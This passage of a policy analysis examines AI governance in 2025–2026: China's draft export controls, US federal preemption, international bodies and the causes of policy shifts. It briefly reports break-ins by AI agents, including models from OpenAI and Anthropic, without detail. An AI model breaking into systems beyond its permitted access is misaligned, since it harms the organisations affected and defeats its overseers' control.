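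The proposed controls would cover a model's weights, source code and training methods if the model used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. By 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP, but four, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). No Zhipu model was that large, so the company's GLM-5.3 would be covered only if it ranked in the top ten.

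The 10²⁶ figure is an unusual case of a rule spreading between jurisdictions, because they seem to have copied it without needing access to the American market. It first appeared in Biden's 2023 executive order and then in the laws of California and New York. China's commerce ministry, which says it consulted international practice, has now proposed it too.

The ministry's answers to questions, which IT之家 republished, show that the same model would face different treatment depending on how it reaches foreign users:

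| Route abroad for a restricted model | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Not a technology export |
| Small version that runs on the user's device | Not a technology export |
| Publication of the weights | Automatic licence or similar simplified procedure |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
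| Other installation on servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Technology already in the public domain | Outside the controls |

Under the draft revision of China's technology export catalogue, Beijing would supervise transfers of the technology itself but let foreigners keep using Chinese services, so "limiting overseas access" is a misleading summary. Washington's June order, by contrast, stopped foreigners from using a hosted American service. The draft's simplified procedures are not yet final, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, warns companies against treating them as exemptions already in force.

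### What the draft could do to open releases

Registration has not blocked open release so far. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Even an automatic licence would give the Chinese government a chance to intervene before a model is published, a power no Western government has over these companies. Chinese officials could later use that power to require safety tests or to keep the best models in China.

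Some of the proposed bans are closer to Western safety policy concerns. One would cover AI that generates malicious code, meets specified technical thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). It is unclear how officials would treat a general-purpose model, such as GLM-5.3, that can do both. Banning its export would do more to slow the spread of hacking ability than anything Washington has tried, because the ban would apply before the weights were public.

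Several Chinese developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. The timing suggests that the draft ban influenced these decisions, but Zhipu had already delayed GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the ministries published the draft. Alibaba also sells closed models, so it may have withheld the weights to earn more revenue.

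Until the rules become final, the draft gives companies with models above the thresholds a perverse incentive to publish them, because the controls would not cover technology that is already public. ChinaTalk also points out that developers could choose to keep their models just below two trillion parameters.

A tiered system would deal with dangerous models more directly. At a roundtable in May, summarized in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court, Chinese legal experts proposed simple registration for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release for the most sensitive frontier models. Their proposal resembles the tiered release that Özcan and colleagues proposed in Brussels, though the Chinese experts would let the state keep the most sensitive models for domestic use.

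### American states and federal preemption

In the United States, the new jurisdictions are states. After California and New York passed laws on frontier developers, companies had more reason to ask Congress for a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject (preemption).

The Trump administration wanted preemption too but has had trouble getting it. By March 2026 Congress had twice failed to pass it as part of unrelated bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous, prompting threats of legal action. The Justice Department also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

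Pressure on individual legislatures was more effective. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a state senator in the Republican primary, so the issue does not seem to have hurt him with voters.

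In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that would have blocked state laws on the development of AI for three years while leaving states free to regulate its use. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans, undergo audits by licensed auditors every six months and face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the main duties would also have expired after three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, objected to blocking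 state laws.

The sponsors later split the draft and introduced its safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which uses the 10²⁶ threshold. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, this would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

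State laws improved the bargaining position of people who want federal regulation. Before California acted, developers faced almost no binding safety duties if a federal bill failed. Now they would still face several sets of state duties, so developers have a reason to want federal preemption, and Congress can ask them to accept federal duties in exchange.

That exchange depends on whether the federal law sets a maximum or a minimum for state requirements. Suppose a developer spends $12 million a year complying with three state laws, and complying with a single federal law would cost $9 million. If the federal law replaces the state laws, the developer saves $3 million a year. If stricter states can keep duties that cost another $4 million, the developer pays $13 million and would prefer no federal law.

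After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began to rework the bill into a federal minimum that would preempt only weaker state laws. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

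She would still need Republican votes, because Democrats will have 56 seats in the next Senate, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January must start again. If Trump vetoed the bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Democrats have also taken full control of six more state governments, so developers may face additional state laws before Congress passes anything. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, strong vetoes in Washington make it more likely that states will add new rules alongside existing ones (layering) than that Congress will replace the existing rules (displacement).

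None of these versions would do much to regulate the open-weight developers that have worried US policymakers most. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and the state laws. An American developer could be subject to a federal law and several state laws while its main open-weight competitor was subject to none of them.

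### Rival international bodies

Governments can also gain influence by changing where countries negotiate. In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane describe how states that dislike an international institution use another one to challenge its rules or purpose. They can move the issue to an existing body (regime shifting) or set up a new one (competitive regime creation). For example, Germany and its partners helped found the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, partly because they thought the International Energy Agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power.

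China's World AI Cooperation Organization could be a similar case. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not among the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States convened in November 2024. A Chinese-led body gives Beijing a place to set the agenda without asking for admission to that network.

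The October export proposal gives countries a practical reason to join, because China's commerce ministry promises easier technology exports between the organization's members for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. A government that wants Chinese models installed on local servers might value this more than taking part in meetings about testing methods. Easier exports matter most to countries that already depend on these models. In India, for example, businesses that use Qwen and DeepSeek face uncertainty about future releases, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

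The safety institutes compare methods for testing advanced models, while the Chinese organization emphasises access and development. Because the two bodies so far offer different things, a country could reasonably join both, which makes this a weak case of contested multilateralism. They would become real rivals if the Chinese organization issued its own safety standards and developers could choose whichever standards were easier to meet.

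In late 2025 the members of the safety institutes' network renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the American and British institutes had done. The narrower purpose may help the network survive political changes, since governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to measure a model, as Britain and the United States did for Kimi K3. But a network for measurement cannot require a developer to withhold anything from release.

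### The US–China dialogue and open weights

After a 2026 summit in Beijing, the governments of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI governance. American media reported that the summit agenda included non-state actors' misuse of open-source tools, though neither government confirmed this. Axios reported that the two governments agreed in September to a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

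Loke and Casper think open-weight models are the best place to start. Researchers in either country can download the other's models and test them, so neither side has to rely on the other's word. Both governments also want open models to succeed and would suffer from the public reaction if one caused a disaster. Loke and Casper suggest a technical working group that could develop shared standards for high-risk models and eventually agree on abilities that no developer should release.

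Two countries that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain an agreement more easily when breaches are sure to be noticed, and published weights make a breach easy to detect. But the breach can be detected only after publication, when nobody can recall the model. An agreement would therefore have to require testing before release, and neither country could confirm from the weights alone that the other had done it.

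Current American and Chinese policies are another obstacle. In August the White House exempted open-weight models from its testing, so American negotiators would be asking Beijing for something Washington does not require of Meta or Nvidia. Beijing proposes automatic licences for most open releases, and it promotes open models partly because they reduce the effect of American chip controls. Either government could also use a safety standard to exclude the other's companies, as Loke and Casper acknowledge.

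The two governments have more in common on hacking by criminals and other non-state groups. China's commerce ministry cites this danger as a reason for its proposed export bans, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Washington and Beijing could agree to test open-weight models for the ability to build complete attacks, and to delay the release of any that exceed an agreed level. This would affect few models and give defenders time to fix flaws. Washington would first have to end its exemption, and Beijing would have to make its automatic licence conditional on the test results.

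## Does entry explain the changes, or do elections, incidents and profits?

New developers and new regulators arrived in the same three years as a change of government in Washington, a sharp rise in models' hacking ability and several break-ins by AI agents. AI companies also had far more money at stake in 2026 than in 2023. An arrangement that changed after DeepSeek or Moonshot released a model may therefore have changed for some other reason.

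Four explanations for the changes are plausible. Entry may have changed what the parties could get outside the arrangement. A new government may have wanted something different. A new capability or an accident may have forced officials to act. Companies may also have followed their commercial interests, as they would have regardless of who entered.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Who should move first | Reasons they should give |
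|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Soon after an entrant's release, with no earlier plan to make the change | A party losing sales or bargaining power to the entrant | The entrant, or the futility of restraint while others go ahead |
| Change of government | Soon after a handover, often following a campaign promise | The new officeholders | Their programme and their predecessors' mistakes |
| Capability jump or incident | Within weeks or months of the event | Officials, or the company whose model was involved | The danger that the event revealed |
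| Commercial interest | When a rule starts to cost money or a bill threatens to | Companies, mostly by lobbying | Innovation and competitiveness |

When a policy change follows a model release, the timing is weaker evidence that the release caused it than it looks, because entrants release models so often. In the summer of 2026 a notable Chinese open-weight model appeared about once a month: GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. If releases came at random at that rate, about 63% of policy changes (1 − e⁻¹) would come within a month after a release by chance.

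The reasons people give can mislead too. Abiri argues that rivalry with China has become an all-purpose argument for deregulation, which suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. In 2025, for example, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. Abiri argues against deregulation, but his point is a good reason to give less weight to official references to foreign competitors, especially those that name no particular model.

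The table below rates the evidence for each explanation in five changes.

| Change | Entry | Change of government | Jump or incident | Commercial interest | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the 2023 order, January 2025 | None | Strong | None | Weak | Displacement |
| Anthropic's policy revision, February 2026 | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial | Displacement |
| SB 1047 to SB 53, 2024–2025 | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Layering |
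| US testing order and exemption, summer 2026 | Weak for the order, partial for the exemption | None | Strong for the order | Partial for the order, strong for the exemption | Layering, then conversion |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Weak | Partial | Strong | Strong for its terms | Layering |

### The repeal and DeepSeek R1

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. About a month later, Donald Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel it "on day one", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. His stated concern was censorship, and in the same sentence he promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech.

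The Republican Party put the repeal in its platform (Fortune, 2024), and convention delegates adopted the platform on 15 July 2024 (Ballotpedia, *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*). By November, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told The Washington Times (2024) that he fully expected the repeal.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, along with many of Biden's other actions (Wiley Rein, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). On the same day, DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and claimed that it performed on par with OpenAI's o1. The Washington Times (2025) covered both events in one article, and because they share a date, readers could easily mistake one for the cause of the other.

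But Trump had promised the repeal more than 13 months before R1 was released. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), issued three days after the repeal, presented it as fulfilling that promise and did not mention DeepSeek or China. The political reaction to R1 came a week after the repeal, once American technology shares had lost about $1 trillion. Trump then called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025). The administration appeared to have been as surprised as investors, according to Meyer (2025).

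A general fear of Chinese competition may have been behind the repeal. Officials said that Biden's rules threatened American technological leadership, and some of Trump's supporters welcomed the repeal for that reason. But rivalry with China is much older than any of these models. If it counted as entry, entry could explain almost any American technology policy, and we could no longer use the dates to test that explanation.

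There is little sign that companies drove the repeal either, though many in the industry welcomed it. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that Biden's order was too long but declined to say what in it was harmful. He could presumably have named a harmful provision if the order had been costing his company much.

The Commerce Department's voluntary testing of models before release began under Biden, and its centre has kept such agreements with major developers under Trump (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The agreements have therefore outlasted a change of government, the renaming of the centre and the arrival of several entrants, including R1's developer. By the earlier calculation, they cost a company little in staff or lost sales and kept it in good standing with Washington, so a new rival gave companies little reason to leave.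 Biden's reporting requirement did end, but no entrant helped bring that about.

### Anthropic's revision

Anthropic's February 2026 policy fits the entry explanation better, at least in the reasons the company gave. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", in an interview quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. But those competitors were not necessarily entrants, since OpenAI and Google were already Anthropic's rivals when it wrote the first version of the policy in 2023, and Anthropic did not single out any newcomer when it explained the change.

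The old policy also had an exception for careless rivals, which GovAI traces through its versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor racing towards a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had therefore made its promise conditional three months before R1. If a particular entrant had forced Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in 2026, the obvious response would have been to invoke this exception and name the developer. Instead, Anthropic replaced its high default safeguards, which it could lower if others were careless, with more modest ones that it would raise if others did the same or if it had a clear lead.

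The effort required was probably part of the reason. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, emphasised how much work the existing protections had taken and claimed that the strictest level of security was not currently possible. He also thought sufficient regulation was unlikely. This gives the 2024 election an indirect role, because a national rule binding every developer would have removed much of the disadvantage of acting alone.

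A week before the new policy took effect, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the "incredible amount of commercial pressure" the company faced. Enterprise AI World also points to threats from the Defense Department at the time. The timing of those threats suggests a cause as strongly as the timing of any entrant's release does, but a rewrite on this scale probably began before the dispute.

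Competition influenced Anthropic, but the company's publications don't show whether newcomers added much to the pressure from OpenAI and Google.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California had the same governor, the same party in control of the legislature and the same bill sponsor, Scott Wiener, in September 2024 and September 2025, so a change of state government cannot explain why the first bill failed and the second passed. Trump's return may have helped the second bill by making federal rules less likely, but Wiener had wanted a state law before that.

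DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, between the two bills. California then passed a binding law where it had none, although it was weaker than the one Wiener first wanted. If entry mainly made regulation harder to sustain, the state should have retreated further instead.

Commercial interest explains the content of SB 53 much better. After the veto, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended an approach based largely on transparency. Companies had meanwhile been writing their own safety frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for the laws in California and New York. SB 53 therefore required the largest developers to continue, under legal supervision, what most of them were already doing.

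Open-weight developers did influence this outcome, since they had objected most strongly to the shutdown duty in SB 1047. But the most important of them was Meta, an established company and one of the original signatories of the White House commitments. Its decision to publish its weights had mattered more than the entry of any new developer.

### The testing order and the exemption

President Trump, who repealed Biden's order, signed one of his own in June 2026, with no election in between. Ropes & Gray (2026) call it his administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. The alarm over Mythos in April had sped up officials' work, according to The Straits Times, and the new tests concerned hacking. Unusually, the timing, the first mover and the reasons all support the same explanation, that the alarm prompted the order.

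Commercial interest had more effect on the terms. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, reports only two notable changes to the text after lobbying delayed the order in May. One shortened the period of government access, and the other added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

Officials announced the exemption of open-weight models on 4 August, 19 days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The exemption looks like the best evidence that entry explains the changes, but the June order had given officials 60 days to design the framework, so they were due to finish around 1 August whatever Moonshot did. The White House had also ruled out compulsory permits in that order, six weeks before the launch.

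Kimi K3 also led some officials the other way, towards a ban. Moonshot caused the dispute, but American businesses with money at stake did most of the bargaining.

Drafts of the framework from June and early July could show how much Kimi K3 mattered. If they already excluded open-weight models, Kimi K3 changed only the press coverage. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish even the final version, so outsiders are unlikely to see the drafts soon.

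Companies and officials may disagree about which hacking abilities count as "state of the art" under the final version, Xinhua reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. Officials could later narrow or widen the programme by reinterpreting that phrase, without a new order and perhaps without outsiders noticing.

### The September accord

Incidents explain the accord's timing fairly well. It came after the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and nine days after OpenAI's further failure on 20 September. Its measure on internal controls nearly describes what had gone wrong.

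The midterm elections may also have contributed. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the vote, and more than half of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, Lau and colleagues report. Electoral politics could have mattered even without a change of government, because governments also respond to elections they fear. No public evidence shows that the election determined when he signed it.

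The accord's mild terms suit the companies' interests because they delay no launches. The entry of new developers adds little to this explanation. If the six signatories had feared that signing would lose them customers to Moonshot or Zhipu, they could have made their promises conditional on those developers joining, but they did not. This is only weak evidence against entry as a general cause, because signing committed them to so little.

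### American encryption exports, 1996–2000

The US government used to treat strong encryption software as a munition. By the early 1990s, American companies could export encryption software easily only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. That length gives about 1.1 trillion possible keys, and each extra bit doubles the number.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program with far stronger encryption, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export controls. Companies could then sell 56-bit products abroad for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a spare key. This was a conversion, because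 the government used an export rule to change how companies designed their products.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. At the end of that year the US government stopped requiring key recovery for 56-bit products. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States, in 35 countries, including at least 167 products that used strong encryption. From January 2000 American companies could sell products with keys of any length to most private customers abroad after a single review, and programmers could post encryption source code online once they had notified the government.

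Clinton was president throughout, so a change of government cannot explain the reversal. Entry can explain much of it, because the rules were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreigners. But those companies also lobbied hard, and the 1998 machine showed that 56-bit keys were weak. In May 1999 a federal appeals court also ruled that the limits on publishing source code violated free speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Even in hindsight, it is difficult to say which of these factors was decisive.

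The comparison with AI fails for three reasons. First, a skilled programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, whereas training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, so a government has some chance of slowing the next entrant. Second, longer encryption keys eventually made little practical difference, but AI models keep improving, and a government that gives up on controlling last year's models can still try to control this year's. Third, strong encryption mainly protected its users, and the government lost access to their messages. A model that can build complete attacks lets its users do much more harm to others.

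### Export credits and China

Governments often lend money to foreign customers who buy from domestic exporters. If every government offers cheaper loans to win the same sale, taxpayers lose and no exporter gains an advantage. Since 1978 a group of mostly rich countries has limited this competition through the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits, a voluntary agreement hosted by the OECD. Members accept minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods, and buyers normally must pay at least 15% of the price up front.

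China never joined the Arrangement, and its state banks became very large lenders in the 2000s. By the US Export-Import Bank's count, the Arrangement covered nearly all official export finance in 1999 but only about a third in 2013. Kristen Hopewell (2021), in *Power Transitions and Global Trade Governance*, argues that China's lending outside the rules has undermined them. Members also caused some of the fall by increasing kinds of support that the Arrangement did not cover.

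Members can match a rival lender's terms, even if that lender is outside the Arrangement, as long as they tell the other members. In 2011 the United States did this for a proposed sale of General Electric locomotives to Pakistan, after China had offered more generous finance. This provision, which resembles OpenAI's competitor clause, let members respond to China one sale at a time while keeping the general rules in place. That is a major reason the Arrangement drifted for years instead of collapsing.

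Attempts to bind the entrant mostly failed. The United States and China began talks on wider rules in 2012, but Western governments suspended them in November 2020 after little progress. In July 2023 the Arrangement's members loosened their own terms, partly because of Chinese competition and partly because of the cost of clean energy projects. They allowed repayment over up to 15 years for most sales and 22 years for many climate-friendly projects. Brazil had accepted common rules for aircraft finance in 2007 because it needed to settle a long and expensive subsidy dispute between its manufacturer Embraer and Canada's Bombardier. China had less reason to accept common rules because it was gaining customers from outside the Arrangement.

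A subsidised loan costs the lender money every time, so even China could not undercut everyone everywhere, whereas a developer pays nothing more when another person copies its published model. A government can also match one Chinese loan without changing its terms for other buyers, while an AI company that relaxes a safeguard usually does so for many customers at once. The government can offer stricter terms on its next loan, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

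### Who could make the change alone

Displacement happened where one party could act alone. Trump could repeal Biden's order with a signature, and Anthropic could rewrite its own policy with its board's approval. Neither needed a new developer to enter first. Mahoney and Thelen's account pointed to drift for voluntary pledges, but the fact that nobody outside Anthropic could stop it from replacing the text now seems more important. This interpretation came after the outcome was known, so it needs testing on the next pledge.

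Officials and legislators usually turned to layering when they wanted to address a new danger and could not, or did not need to, remove existing arrangements, as with SB 53, the June order and the accord. Conversion required officials to have room to interpret a rule, as the Clinton administration had with export licences and the Trump administration had with the June order. Export credits are the clearest case of drift. Members still wanted the rules and needed one another's consent to change them, while the most important lender was not a member.

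Entry seems to put pressure on the terms of an arrangement, but usually not to trigger the change itself. The evidence for this is very strong for the repeal, where Trump's promise came first, and fairly strong for the June order. But private drafts or internal records could easily overturn the table's ratings for Anthropic's revision and the August exemption.

The choice of cases is also biased against entry as an explanation. All five AI changes were public events with a date, because people notice and report such events. Drift happens without one, so if entrants mainly reduce what existing promises achieve, a list of announced changes will leave out much of their effect.

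The older cases moved slowly too. Almost nine years passed between PGP's release and the encryption rules of 2000, and China had been lending on a large scale for well over a decade before the export-credit members rewrote their terms. By comparison, DeepSeek's R1 had been out for less than two years by December 2026.
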